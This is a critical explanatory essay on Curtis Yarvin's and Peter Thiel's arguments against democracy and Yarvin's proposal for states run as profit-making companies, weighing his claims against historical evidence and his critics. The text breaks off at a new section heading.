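# Curtis Yarvin's and Peter Thiel's critiques of democracy and the case for government by executives or technology firms

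## Who Yarvin and Thiel are, and the claims at issue

Curtis Yarvin and Peter Thiel are Americans from the technology industry who have argued in print against democracy. Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, wants to replace the elected government of the United States with one run like a company, under a chief executive with full power. Thiel, a billionaire investor, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Press coverage often pairs them, with Yarvin as the theorist and Thiel as the funder. That is partly accurate, since they are friends and Thiel's firm invested in Yarvin's company, but their published opinions differ.

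### Curtis Yarvin

Yarvin, born in 1973, spent part of his childhood abroad as the son of an American diplomat. According to *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin* (Kofman, 2025), the Spanish edition of a New Yorker profile, he skipped three grades, graduated from Brown University at 18 and dropped out of a computer science doctorate at Berkeley to work in software. He made about a million dollars when his employer went public, bought an apartment and lived on the rest for several years while he read about computing and political theory on his own.

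Yarvin dates his break with conventional politics to the 2004 presidential election. A veterans' group allied with George W. Bush's campaign accused the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, of lying about his service in Vietnam. Yarvin believed the accusation, which Kofman describes as a conspiracy theory, and expected Kerry to withdraw. When Kerry didn't, Yarvin started to wonder what else he had been wrong to trust, including democracy.

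By then Yarvin was already close to libertarianism, the view that the state should do little beyond protecting people and their property. Libertarians judge a government mainly by how little it interferes, which can easily lead them to care less about who chose it. Yarvin made this shift after reading Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German-born economist who argues that a monarch, who owns the country, will look after it better than a politician who holds office for only a few years.

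In April 2007 Yarvin started a blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, under the name Mencius Moldbug. It ran until 2014, though he largely stopped posting in 2013. Its best-known series, the 2008 "Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives", was 120,000 words long. The anti-democratic school of thought that grew out of the blog is called neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment. Yarvin also wrote there about race. He holds that populations differ in average intelligence for biological reasons, and he rejects the label of white nationalist.

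His other project is Urbit, a computer network he began designing in 2002, in which each user would run a personal server instead of leaving data with a large company. In 2013 he co-founded a firm, Tlon, to build it. Users own "planets", "stars" or "galaxies" in a fixed hierarchy, and in the first design Yarvin gave himself the rank of prince. Urbit has cost an estimated 30 million dollars, and Kofman compares the result to an old internet message board. Yarvin left Tlon in 2019 and returned in 2024. In 2020 he began a newsletter, *Gray Mirror*, under his own name, and by mid-2025 it was the third most popular history publication on Substack.

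### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel was born in Germany in 1967 and raised mostly in California. He studied philosophy and law at Stanford, then started a hedge fund with $1 million from family and friends, but it did poorly. According to The New York Review of Books, a 23-year-old programmer named Max Levchin approached him after a guest lecture at Stanford in 1998 with an idea for encrypting handheld devices. Thiel invested $240,000, and the company they founded became PayPal. It later merged with X.com, a rival that Elon Musk had started.

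Thiel became Facebook's first outside investor in 2004, when he put $500,000 into the company a few months after its launch, according to BuzzFeed News. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies. His book on start-ups, *Zero to One* (2014), written with his employee Blake Masters, has sold more than three million copies, according to The New Republic.

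It is less clear how far the rest of the industry follows him. Max Chafkin, a Bloomberg journalist, argues in his biography *The Contrarian* (2021), quoted in Wiener's *What Is It About Peter Thiel?* (2021), that Thiel created the ideology that came to define Silicon Valley. If he did, much of the industry was slow to adopt it. Few of his peers joined him in backing Donald Trump in 2016, and Kofman describes such support as a way to become a pariah in Silicon Valley at the time.

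### What connects the two men

The firmest evidence of a link between Thiel and Yarvin is financial. Two large venture firms, Thiel's Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, invested in Tlon. Thiel had also given 100,000 dollars in 2011 to John Burnham, who later founded Tlon with Yarvin. This establishes a business relationship but little more. Tlon's project, Urbit, was the kind of software project such firms fund, and an investor can back a founder without sharing his politics. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz made a similar point in 2025, writing that one can read Yarvin without becoming a monarchist.

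Their private correspondence is better evidence of the friendship. In May 2009 Yarvin praised Thiel's essay on his blog, and soon afterwards, Kofman reports, the two met at Thiel's house in San Francisco and began to correspond. Yarvin's emails were long and preachy, and Thiel's were short. In 2014 Thiel asked, in the English wording given in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), "How dangerous is it that we are being linked?" He took comfort in the thought that their opponents would not believe in a conspiracy even if one hit them over the head. Corey Pein, who wrote about Thiel's money in Tlon for The Baffler, says that Thiel publicly responded to a question about the link by calling him a conspiracy theorist.

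The 2014 email shows that Thiel knew his association with Yarvin could hurt him and kept it up anyway, but not which of Yarvin's ideas he accepted. The only advice from that year that Kofman describes in detail is fairly mundane. Before the tour for *Zero to One*, Thiel asked Yarvin how to dodge questions about bringing more women into technology.

Other people also place Yarvin and Thiel together. Hoppe remembers meeting Yarvin at a small gathering at Thiel's house, where Thiel had invited Hoppe to present his ideas. The invitation shows that Thiel was interested in the anti-democratic literature and went to one of Yarvin's sources for it. According to Tablet, Thiel was in the audience when Yarvin returned to public speaking in February 2020.

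Shortly after the 2016 election, Yarvin told Milo Yiannopoulos, then an editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, in a widely quoted email that he had been "coaching Thiel". BuzzFeed News published the exchange in 2017 from a cache of leaked emails, and Thiel declined to comment. The email is good evidence that Yarvin made the claim but weak evidence that it was true, since he was boasting about a famous friend to someone who wanted access to that friend. The rest of the exchange also weakens the claim. When Yiannopoulos agreed that Thiel needed guidance on politics, Yarvin answered "Less than you might think!" and called him "fully enlightened", which suggests Thiel had reached his views without a coach. Yarvin added that he had watched the election at Thiel's house, and *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* (Prokop, 2022) also reports that he was there.

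The weakest item is the description of Yarvin as "house political philosopher" of the "Thielverse", the circle of founders, writers and employees around Thiel. The label comes from Chafkin's biography, where it summarizes how people in that circle saw Yarvin. Later articles repeat it, sometimes without credit, as MR Online does. Thiel never gave Yarvin the title, except perhaps in a painting that Kofman noticed in Yarvin's house. The painting, a gift from Thiel, shows Yarvin as a character card from a role-playing game, with the caption "Philosopher".

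It is unclear who influenced whom. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*, which is hostile to both men, attributes Thiel's 2009 sentence to "Yarvinite glee". That's possible, since Yarvin's blog was two years old by then and Kofman says that Thiel befriended him after reading it. But the essay came out before the two had met, and Thiel had been a libertarian for years, so he could have reached that view on his own. Kofman also says, in the 2025 New Yorker podcast episode *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King*, that Yarvin gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* plausibly suggests that Yarvin influenced wealthy readers mostly by giving them permission to say what they already half believed.

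### The political terms

Both men criticise liberal democracy, in which citizens choose the government in competitive elections, and law, courts and individual rights limit what the winners can do. An elected government may still violate rights, and an unelected one may respect some of them. Thiel's 2009 complaint depends on this difference between having elections and protecting rights.

Autocracy means rule by one person or a small group that the ruled cannot remove by lawful means. Yarvin calls himself a monarchist and disputes the label "fascist", but his ideal state is an autocracy by this definition. He would let a board dismiss the chief executive, but residents could not vote for or against either.

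In a technocracy, people hold power because of their technical or managerial skill, not because they won an election. Most democracies have some technocratic institutions, such as central banks. Running the whole state this way is a problem because nobody outside the expert class can then hold the experts accountable when they fail.

The technocracy movement drew wide attention in the American press in 1932, at the bottom of the Great Depression, when an engineer named Howard Scott and a group at Columbia University argued that politicians and businessmen could not run an industrial economy and that engineers could. Scott's organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, wanted to merge North America into a single "Technate", abolish money, and give everyone an equal allowance of certificates measured in units of energy. The craze faded within months, but the organisation survived, and one of its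 leaders in Canada was Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather. Technocracy Incorporated ran no candidates and expected the existing system to collapse by itself, and Yarvin now gives his followers similar advice. However, Scott wanted to get rid of prices and profit, while Yarvin wants the state to run on them.

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit and voice. A customer who dislikes a product can buy from someone else (exit) or complain until the company improves it (voice). Citizens can likewise move away (exit) or vote, protest and petition (voice). Yarvin would abolish elections and leave people only exit, so that someone unhappy with one small state would move to another. Hirschman worried that easy exit can weaken voice. For example, when the parents who care most move their children out of a failing school, the school loses the people who would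 have fought to fix it.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about these men tend to slide between three different propositions:

- (a) democracy governs badly;
- (b) an executive with the powers of a company chief would govern better;
- (c) technology founders or technology firms should be the ones to hold that power.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone who accepts (a) might want stronger courts, a smaller state or a different voting system, and someone who accepts (b) might want a general or a hereditary king in charge. The Technocrats of the 1930s believed (a) but rejected (b), since they despised company management nearly as much as they despised Congress.

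Yarvin has asserted (a) repeatedly, in different forms. He has called democracy a "dangerous, malignant form of government", as Prokop records, and at other times he has said that the United States is hardly a democracy, because unelected professors, journalists and officials hold the real power. The second complaint weakens the first, since if voters aren't in control, the failures of American government are poor evidence against giving them control.

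Yarvin has asserted (b) just as plainly, writing that the way to get effective management is to "find the right person, and put him or her in charge." He recognizes the danger of this and proposes the board as a safeguard. In the 2008 letter he granted that if the chief executive turned out to be a Hitler or a Stalin, the plan would have recreated Nazism or Stalinism, and he told Prokop that "an unaccountable autocracy is a real problem".

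On (c) his record is mixed. In the 2008 letter he suggested someone like Steve Jobs or Marc Andreessen for the job. In 2020, The Bulwark notes, he wrote of the ideal monarch that "the closest match is a startup CEO", and a year later he imagined a "startup state" run by a visionary who already ran two groundbreaking companies. In 2022 he proposed that a re-elected Trump put Musk in charge of the executive branch. But in 2011 his two candidates for American monarch were Trump and Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, and his examples of a "startup guy" include Napoleon and Lenin. He seems to admire the temperament of people who build an organisation from nothing and command it absolutely, and he thinks Silicon Valley has a lot of them. The Bulwark observes that he has compared rulers to founders more often over the years, and that the comparison flatters his current readers.

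Thiel has published much less on these claims. His 2009 sentence resembles (a) but is not quite the same claim, because it describes democracy as a threat to freedom, and a competent government could also threaten freedom. He comes closest to (b) in *Zero to One*, which argues that the companies that create new technology often resemble feudal monarchies, and that a single founder can plan decades ahead where a bureaucracy cannot. That is a theory of companies, and the lesson he draws is for business. When The Atlantic asked him about Yarvin's programme in 2023, he said he did not think it would "work", though he found Yarvin an "interesting and powerful" historian.

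As for (c), neither the 2009 essay nor *Zero to One* proposes that technology founders should govern a country, and the essay mostly looks for ways out of politics. Balaji Srinivasan, who also befriended Yarvin through the blog, stated something like (c) more clearly in a 2013 speech, shortly before he became a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. He called for a society that people would join by choice, eventually outside the United States, with technology running it.

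## Yarvin's case against democracy

Yarvin built his case against democracy over little more than a year of blogging, from "A Formalist Manifesto" in April 2007, through "Against political freedom" later that year, to the Open Letter of 2008. The posts digress and often skip steps, but he argues roughly that people fight over power when nobody clearly owns it, and that elections keep the fight going. He thinks unelected professors and journalists have won that fight in the United States, while voters still believe they are in charge.

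### Violence and ownership

Yarvin begins the manifesto with the claim that violence is the main problem of politics, and he treats it as an engineering problem, not a moral one. According to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), a hostile commentary on the manifesto, he rejects pacifism because it doesn't solve violence. He also rejects social justice, by which he means equal shares of everything, because he thinks nobody knows how to equalise things and the equality wouldn't last.

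Yarvin argues that people fight when they want the same thing and can't predict who will get it. Two farmers who both want a field are in conflict, but if one has a deed that everyone expects to hold, neither has much to gain from attacking the other. Yarvin therefore wants to reduce violence by making ownership clear, including ownership of power. He calls this formalism, which means finding out who really controls something and recording that control as a legal title. *OL9* (2008), the ninth chapter of the Open Letter, describes the aim as adjusting the law "to recognize the reality of government power".

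Democracy fails this test, in his view, because the state takes in an enormous revenue that no law assigns to an owner. In *Against political freedom* he calls the use of politics for one's own benefit "simply lawless extortion". Since everyone else is trying to do the same, he concludes that democratic politics is an extremely limited war. He describes a party as a group of people allied to seize power, and argues that it leaves its followers unarmed only when they are more useful that way.

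The obvious reply is that an election is a rule that tells people in advance who gets to decide. The losers know when they can try again, so they have a reason to wait. Yarvin partly concedes this. He says that states with two or more parties do better than one-party states because no party can openly send the revenue to its own supporters, so the parties compromise and the result "may approach something like the rule of law". But he considers the arrangement unstable, since one party can destroy its rivals, or the civil service and the press can become a party of their own.

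The deeds are a bigger problem for Yarvin's argument. A deed keeps the peace between farmers because a court and a police force enforce it, and no comparable authority exists above a sovereign. Yarvin recommends Frederick the Great's book *Anti-Machiavel* to anyone wondering what went wrong in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Frederick published it in 1740, and in December of that year he invaded Silesia, which belonged to the Habsburg heiress Maria Theresa. Her title was very clear, and Frederick's own father had formally recognised her right to inherit. The invasion set off eight years of war across Europe.

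### Demotism and the family tree

The democracies fought the Nazis and later outlasted the Soviet Union, and most people think the right side won, which is awkward for an opponent of democracy. Yarvin responds by grouping all three systems together. He uses the word "demotism" for any system that claims to rule in the people's name, and he argues that liberal democracy, fascism and communism all grew out of the democratic movement of the nineteenth century. In his account, they all revered the People and worked hard to manage public opinion.

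He borrows the method from biology, which groups species by descent rather than superficial resemblance. A gorilla may look like a baboon to a human, but humans, gorillas and chimpanzees share an ancestor that baboons don't, so all three are equally distant from the baboon. Similarly, Yarvin argues, a dictator may look like a king to a democrat but is more closely related to the democrat. He thinks a baboon that sees apes slaughtering baboons may reasonably fear all apes, and that a sensible person can generalise about demotism in the same way.

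Part of this is right. The Nazis did claim to speak for the German people and spent heavily on propaganda to keep its support. In *OL8* (2008), the eighth chapter of the Open Letter, Yarvin points out that a regime that didn't care about popular approval could have dismissed Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, in 1933. Matt McManus, a political scientist and critic of Yarvin, notes in Commonweal that the historian Robert Paxton also thought mass mobilisation set fascism apart from other far-right movements.

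But shared ancestry doesn't show how a government will behave, which is what Yarvin needs to show. The feature that matters most to people living under a government is whether they can remove it peacefully. Voters in a liberal democracy can, but the subjects of Hitler and Stalin couldn't, so on that measure dictators are closer to kings than to elected leaders. Yarvin himself grants that one-party states are far worse than two-party ones, so he has already identified competition between parties as what made the difference.

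Yarvin also argues that kings are better than dictators. He calls totalitarian states "gangster states" because a dictator holds power only as the strongest criminal in a pyramid of criminals and must use violence to keep it. He says a king holds power under a law of succession that everyone can obey, which makes coups very rare. This doesn't fit the Romanovs, one of the dynasties he names. Guards officers put Elizabeth on the Russian throne in 1741 and Catherine the Great in 1762, and a group of nobles and officers murdered Paul I in 1801. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander quotes the gangster passage and accuses Yarvin of later abandoning his own warnings.

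### The First World War and the historical record

Yarvin supports the family tree with a counterfactual. He finds it hard to imagine the Civil War, the two world wars or the Holocaust in a world where the Stuarts, Bourbons, Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs "still reigned and ruled". The old royal families squabbled, he says, but conscription, total war and mass murder "were not in their playbooks".

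Three of those five families ruled empires that began the First World War. Franz Joseph, a Habsburg, declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Nicholas II, a Romanov, ordered general mobilisation two days later, and Wilhelm II, a Hohenzollern, declared war on Russia on 1 August. All three chose their own ministers and commanded their own armies. The Austrian half of the Habsburg empire had no sitting parliament that summer because the government had suspended it in March. Prussia's kings also conscripted peasants by district from 1733, long before anyone in Prussia could vote.

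Yarvin answers this only in passing, when he imagines a better history in which Prussia "had somehow failed to degenerate into quasi-democratic nationalist militarism". On this view, democratic politics had already corrupted the dynasties by 1914. There is some evidence for this. German men elected a national parliament, nationalist leagues pushed for a bigger fleet and army, and the idea of a whole nation in arms came from revolutionary France, which drafted its population in 1793 and forced the monarchies to copy it.

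No evidence could count against the claim in this form, because a dynasty that keeps the peace counts as a monarchy and one that starts a catastrophe is said to have degenerated. Testing it would require defining degeneration beforehand, perhaps by how far the ruler depended on an elected parliament. By that measure, 1914 is evidence against Yarvin's claim. Russia and Austria-Hungary were the least democratic of the five powers that went to war that summer and the first two to mobilise, while Britain, whose cabinet answered to parliament, entered last. One war can't settle the matter, and Yarvin could instead make the more modest claim that nationalism makes wars larger. That is plausible, but it is an argument against nationalism, which has flourished with and without elections.

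Critics make similar complaints about the rest of his history. Yarvin holds that the United States was soft on communism from Woodrow Wilson onward. McManus points out that Wilson sent soldiers to fight the Bolsheviks and jailed American socialists, and says that Yarvin dismisses such facts as misleading. Yarvin also uses Haiti as an example of what follows when order collapses. McManus says he leaves out that France demanded a crushing payment to the former slaveholders and that the United States isolated the country. emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* (2025) responds to Yarvin's claim that Rome, France and Rwanda produced leaders who united both sides of a divided society by arguing that Rome slowly collapsed under its emperors and that nineteenth-century France had one upheaval after another.

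### Political freedom and personal freedom

Yarvin answers the common objection that even a well-run monarchy takes away people's freedom by distinguishing political freedom from personal freedom. Political freedom is the freedom to do things meant to influence the government, such as voting, demonstrating or printing underground leaflets. Personal freedom covers everything else that people do for its own sake without infringing anyone's rights. His examples, taken from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, are buying and selling, making contracts, choosing a home, a diet and a trade, and bringing up children. He adds choosing one's own medical treatment, associating with whomever one likes and managing one's own money.

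Yarvin thinks democracies protect personal freedom poorly. They regulate trade and contracts heavily, run huge programmes of official education, and decide which drugs people may take. The standard defence is that political freedom protects all other freedoms, because citizens can vote to restore lost ones. He answers that this is no reason to prefer politics to other ways of securing personal freedom, which he thinks are much more effective.

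Yarvin thinks personal freedom is safer without political freedom because a government only censors people it has reason to fear. In his ideal state, residents could not force the government to do anything, even by acting together. There might be a comment box or a customer survey, but nobody would organise because organising would achieve nothing. The state would then have no reason to care what people said, so they could say anything. He proposes that a company run the state, and argues that it would have a motive to treat residents well because they would be its customers.

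In the essay, Yarvin agrees with Hobbes that a government must take all necessary steps to preserve itself, and he says it must have the power to ban political organisations. On that basis he defends Singapore, where opposing the government could cost a person their job. The main difficulty is therefore that free speech without political freedom depends on the state being so secure that nothing residents say could threaten it. Yarvin wishes for a better modern example of such a state than Singapore but doesn't supply one. Singapore also drafts its young men and hangs drug traffickers, so it isn't a good example of personal freedom either.

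The American South is a better test because its governments took one kind of freedom from people they went on ruling. Between 1890 and 1908, southern states took the vote from almost all their Black citizens through poll taxes, literacy tests and new constitutions. In the same decades they passed laws on where Black people could sit, which schools their children could attend and whom they could marry. Some such laws were older, so losing the vote wasn't the only cause. Still, without the vote, Black people couldn't remove the officials who wrote and enforced them.

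Yarvin draws a different lesson from this period. In the eighth chapter of the Open Letter, he contrasts modern historians of Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War when freed slaves could vote, with older writers such as the political scientist John Burgess. He asks readers whom they find more credible and counts it in the older writers' favor that they lived through the events, but his list includes no freed slaves, who lived through them too. Elsewhere he says it is very difficult to argue that the Civil War made anyone's life more pleasant, including the lives of the freed slaves, to which McManus replies that the war freed them.

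### The Cathedral

Yarvin next claims that the United States is not a democracy, if democracy means government by the people. He says real power lies with the accredited universities and the established press, which he calls the Cathedral. In his account, the universities make policy and the press persuades the public to accept it. The permanent civil service carries out the policy, along with the charities and advocacy groups that try to influence it.

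His evidence is mostly that the press and universities agree with each other. In a 2007 post quoted in emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025), he calls the press and university system "essentially one large institution" with few, if any, ideological quarrels inside it. The next year he wrote that Harvard always agrees with Yale and that neither picks a fight with The New York Times. He insists that nobody arranges this, since the Cathedral has no leader and no central committee. Tablet quotes him calling it a "mystery" that institutions with no central connection behave this way.

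He offers several mechanisms for it, scattered over the Open Letter:

- Universities train the officials, and agencies then treat professors as authorities. His example is a historian at the University of Colorado whose centre works with the Environmental Protection Agency.
- Civil servants leak to reporters. The reporters need the stories, the officials use them to win fights inside the government, and both sides gain power.
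- A policy that doesn't work creates permanent jobs for the people running it, so officials who favour such policies do well. A conservative who joins them can attack their jobs and be destroyed, or go along and keep a comfortable post.

The effect is a kind of natural selection that needs only careers and incentives. The neoreactionary blogger Anomaly UK, whom Isegoria quotes, says the Cathedral is "what you get when there are no conspiracies". Jamelle Bouie (2025), in *The Dubious History of America's Most Famous Monarchist*, written for The New York Times, calls Yarvin's picture of a country under a suffocating liberalism "elaborate and conspiratorial". That description often fits Yarvin's tone, as when he calls the people who shape opinion "botmasters", but it isn't quite fair to the theory.

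Yarvin calls newspapers and universities "the Cathedral" because he thinks progressivism is mainstream American Protestantism without God. He relies on a 1924 textbook by the historian Carlton Hayes, which described "Progressive" churches forgetting their differences and uniting against the "Fundamentalists". But Hayes was writing about a quarrel inside the churches, and his account doesn't show that newspapers and universities inherited one side of it.

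Yarvin uses the religious comparison to connect his argument back to democracy. He argues that under popular sovereignty, whoever controls public opinion controls the government, so people always have a reason to seek that control. If the state cut its ties to Harvard and the Times but kept elections, he thinks the same networks would grow back. This lets him blame democracy while denying that the people rule, and it is the strongest part of his argument. But talk radio hosts, churches, advertisers and almost anyone else who shapes opinion have the same incentive, so the argument doesn't explain why professors and journalists should always win control of public opinion.

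Yarvin presents race as a decisive case of Cathedral error. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave up his post at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 2007 after remarks about the intelligence of Africans. In a later interview, Watson and the Harvard scholar Henry Louis Gates agreed that "we don't know" whether populations have equal intelligence. Yarvin concludes that universities and the press, which treat equality as certain, have been lying for decades and are too dishonest to correct themselves. But "we don't know" also contradicts Yarvin, who says in the same chapter that populations are obviously unequal in intelligence. His example only works for readers who already share his view of the science. Nobody has shown that genes cause the gaps in average test scores between racial groups, and large differences in schooling, income and health are a likely explanation.

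There is better evidence for a milder version of the theory. Damon Linker, a political writer who rejects Yarvin's politics, grants in Persuasion's *The Red-Pill Pusher* that there is a lot of "mindless groupthink" in the American elite and that the consensus is wrong far more often than it should be. A reader commenting at Persuasion noticed that the journalist Cathy Young, a severe critic of Yarvin, also reluctantly accepts part of his description. Linker's objection is to the step from groupthink to a united ruling power, which he calls "a cartoonish exaggeration". The highest-rated cable news channel is right-wing, right-wing books become bestsellers, and Linker says he can attack elite opinion in a mainstream publication without coming to harm. (Watson's experience suggests this depends on the subject.)

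Agreement among professors and journalists could also be explained without assuming they have power over the government. *Neutral vs. Conservative* (2017), an essay on media bias, starts with the common account that conservatives disliked what the press and universities reported and left to build Fox News and talk radio. Critics on the right say liberal institutions pushed conservatives out. Either way, once one side has left, the people who remain will agree with each other more. They may also persuade fewer people, because half the country has stopped listening.

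### Do election winners rule?

Yarvin's claim that elected politicians don't govern is easier to check. He describes an argument with his stepfather, a former aide to Democratic senators, who said that Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress from 2000 to 2006. Yarvin answered that they could therefore have abolished the State Department or forced universities to hire equal numbers of pro-life and pro-choice professors, but they did nothing of the kind. The invasion of Iraq was the only major policy he could find that Democrats wouldn't have pursued. He concluded that Republicans have about as much power as the Queen of England.

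His facts are wrong, since Democrats controlled the Senate for about a year and a half of that period, after a Republican senator left the party in 2001. Party control also mattered a good deal for policy. The 2003 tax cut passed the Senate only because the Republican vice president broke a tie. A simpler reason Republicans didn't abolish the State Department is that few of them wanted to and most voters would have objected.

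Yarvin offers a second line of evidence in a passage that Isegoria's *The Cathedral is not mentioned in the Constitution* (2008) reproduces. He argues that politicians who broke completely with elite opinion, such as Joseph McCarthy in the United States and Enoch Powell in Britain, won huge support at first and then fell into disgrace. Those who compromised, such as Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, won on a few issues but had little lasting effect. He says they even helped the Cathedral by accepting the rest of its policies. This argument has the same flaw as his account of 1914, because it treats both conservative defeats and conservative victories as proof of the Cathedral's power.

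Some of Yarvin's predictions were testable, and several have failed. In 2008 he wrote that stable majorities wanted to deport illegal immigrants and end racial preferences, but that no respectable politician would support either cause. He said the Republicans might get into office again but would "never get into power". He admired the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, but expected the Cathedral to absorb it. In 2022 a Supreme Court majority with close ties to that network ended the constitutional right to abortion, and in 2023 it ended racial preferences in university admissions, in a case against Harvard. Donald Trump won the 2024 election on a promise of mass deportation. Yarvin might say that Trump was never respectable, but Trump and the politicians who followed his lead did win office.

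By January 2025, when David Marchese of The New York Times interviewed him, Yarvin was putting the point more mildly. He told Marchese that the problem with democracy is less that it is bad than that it is weak, because majorities vote for things and don't get them. This is easier to defend than the argument from violence, and plenty of supporters of democracy would agree that elected governments struggle to carry out what they promise. But the natural remedy for that weakness is to give the voters' representatives more power. Linker doubts even the complaint, at least where the right is concerned. Franklin Roosevelt could remake the government in the 1930s because he had overwhelming majorities behind him, and even so he failed when he tried to pack the Supreme Court. Yarvin's side has never had majorities like that, and Linker thinks this is because the country "simply isn't as right-wing"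 as Yarvin would like.

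## Yarvin's proposal: a state run as a company

Yarvin thinks governments behave badly because nobody owns them, so he would give the state owners who expect to profit from it. He calls the system neocameralism, after cameralism, the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great's Prussia. He first described it in August 2007 in "Against political freedom", on Unqualified Reservations, and developed it further in late 2008 in a four-part series called "Patchwork". Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* reprints the series.

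### Shareholders, managers and residents

Under neocameralism, a state is a profit-making company that owns a country. Investors can buy and sell its shares, and each share pays an equal part of the profit and carries one vote. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Yarvin uses the term sovereign corporation, or "sovcorp", for a company that owns and governs territory and answers to no higher law. In Unqualified Reservations' *How Dawkins got pwned (part 6)* (2007), he presents it as a special case of the ordinary corporation, which he defines as "just a named pattern of agreement".

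Yarvin prefers shareholders to a king because heirs can be incompetent. He says a family business is fine for a corner store, but a continent needs professionals. Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016), a sympathiser's blog post, argues for having many shareholders because a single owner might run the country for any purpose, while the personal aims of many owners cancel out and leave only their shared aim of a return on their investment.

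The 2008 version has no board, because Yarvin had decided that a board was one more thing that could go wrong. The shareholders directly choose a chief executive, called the Delegate, who has total power over the country. A majority of the shareholders can replace the Delegate at any time for any reason. Yarvin also suggests barring residents from owning shares, since a resident might vote for policies that help him at the other shareholders' expense. Residents would then have no vote in their government and no way to buy one.

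The state would raise its money from a property tax that owners assess themselves. Each owner lists a price for a property and pays a percentage of it every year, and anyone may buy the property at that price. At 5 percent, someone who lists a house at $400,000 pays $20,000 a year. Listing a lower price would reduce the tax but make it more likely that someone buys the house. Yarvin didn't know whether anyone had tried this, but Danish kings used a similar method for centuries on ships passing through the Sound. Captains declared the value of their cargo and paid a percentage of it, and the crown could buy the cargo at that price. The method is harsher on homes than on cargo, because a family that never wants to move must either list its house well above the market price and pay tax on the difference or accept that a stranger can buy it at any moment.

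In 2007 Yarvin assumed that a contract would fix the rate of this tax, so the state could earn more only by making property more valuable, which would give it a good reason to provide safe streets and fair courts. In 2008 he instead wrote of setting the tax at the "Laffer maximum", the rate that brings in the most money. A state that can choose its own rate can earn more by raising it as well as by governing well.

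Residents would sign a contract with the state. They would promise to behave, and the state would promise to protect them and their property, compensate them for crime, and let them leave with their belongings. The state would appoint the arbitrator for any dispute, and appeals would go to the Delegate, who could suspend the contract. Yarvin acknowledges that nobody could enforce the contract against the state. He expects the state to keep its word anyway, because people will pay much more for land where they can trust the government. Everyone, including visitors, would carry a trackable identity card and submit to DNA and iris scans, and the state would know where every car was and who was in it. He thinks this is safe because the government would gain nothing by hurting its customers.

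Yarvin imagines tens or even hundreds of thousands of these states, each holding a small territory, or "patch". His running example is San Francisco under a company called Friscorp. He calls the arrangement Patchwork and says that civilisation flowered when it was most divided, as in ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914. Those were also times of frequent war. Yarvin replies that states run for profit would rarely attack each other, because war is seldom profitable and they could always be deterred. That depends on their executives judging a rival's strength correctly, and real executives often misjudge their competitors.

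In Hirschman's terms, the design is "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" It works only if shareholders can remove the executive and residents can leave.

### The cryptographic command lock

In December 2007, the economist Arnold Kling questioned on the economics site Econlib whether shareholders could keep control. He argued that a corporate state moves the problem of preventing violence into corporate governance. Nobody stages an armed coup at Microsoft, because the government wouldn't allow it. If Microsoft owned all the land around Seattle and had no authority above it, a clique of colonels would have plenty of reason to try. He noted that the Latin American juntas of the 1950s were constantly overthrowing each other.

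Yarvin's answer is a cryptographic command lock, under which weapons work only with a code. The shareholders control a master key through secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented in 1979. It splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any 51 pieces out of 100 can rebuild it, while 50 are useless. The shareholders must regularly use the master key to reauthorise the Delegate, whose authority passes down through the officers to individual weapons. If the Delegate turns against the shareholders, they authorise a replacement, and the rebels' weapons stop working while loyal units' weapons still work. Yarvin thinks it might take a few days to have the old Delegate "captured and shot".

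In the version with a board, the directors would hold the key that overrides the executive's. Astral Codex Ten points out that the executive might arrest the directors and torture them for the key, and suggests that they could live abroad or stay anonymous.

Yarvin says the design can work only because of modern encryption, and that this is why history has no examples of it. Anomaly UK agrees that shareholders couldn't control a sovereign company without cryptographic locks on its weapons, but doubts that such locks are practical, and so falls back on hereditary monarchy. The United States has fitted nuclear weapons with code locks since the 1960s, but these weapons number only a few thousand and are heavily guarded, while Yarvin wants locks on every rifle in the country.

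A commenter named Devin Finbarr pressed him on this under a post by Kling at Econlib (2009). Finbarr wrote that soldiers could smuggle in ordinary guns, that somebody would have to remember to lock the new weapons developed in the army's own laboratories, and that somebody would have to control the software. Yarvin replied that such a conspiracy would need hundreds or thousands of people, any of whom would do better by reporting it than by joining it. This reasonable answer helps explain why coups are rare in established democracies. But Yarvin added that democracies are also protected by the natural sympathy between voters and soldiers, which his state would lack.

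Finbarr then said that everyone in the chain of command would know the state was very profitable and that the money was going to strangers. Yarvin partly gave way. He would hand out the first shares widely, including to soldiers, and stop people from selling them for a time, and he granted that cryptography "can preserve a stable regime, but not create one." So at the start the owners would still depend on the loyalty of armed men, as kings did. (Elsewhere he gives the shareholders "invincible robot armies", which would remove the soldiers from the problem.)

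The lock also protects only a majority. If the holders of 51 percent of the shares appointed a Delegate who paid dividends to them alone, the other 49 percent couldn't sue, as they would in an ordinary company, because no court is above a sovereign company. Anomaly UK, who also noticed this gap, says early companies wrote protections for small shareholders into their own rules before the law required them, because people wouldn't have bought shares otherwise. A sovereign company could write the same rules, but its majority could later ignore them, and Yarvin relies on competition between states to discourage that.

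### Is a state like Apple?

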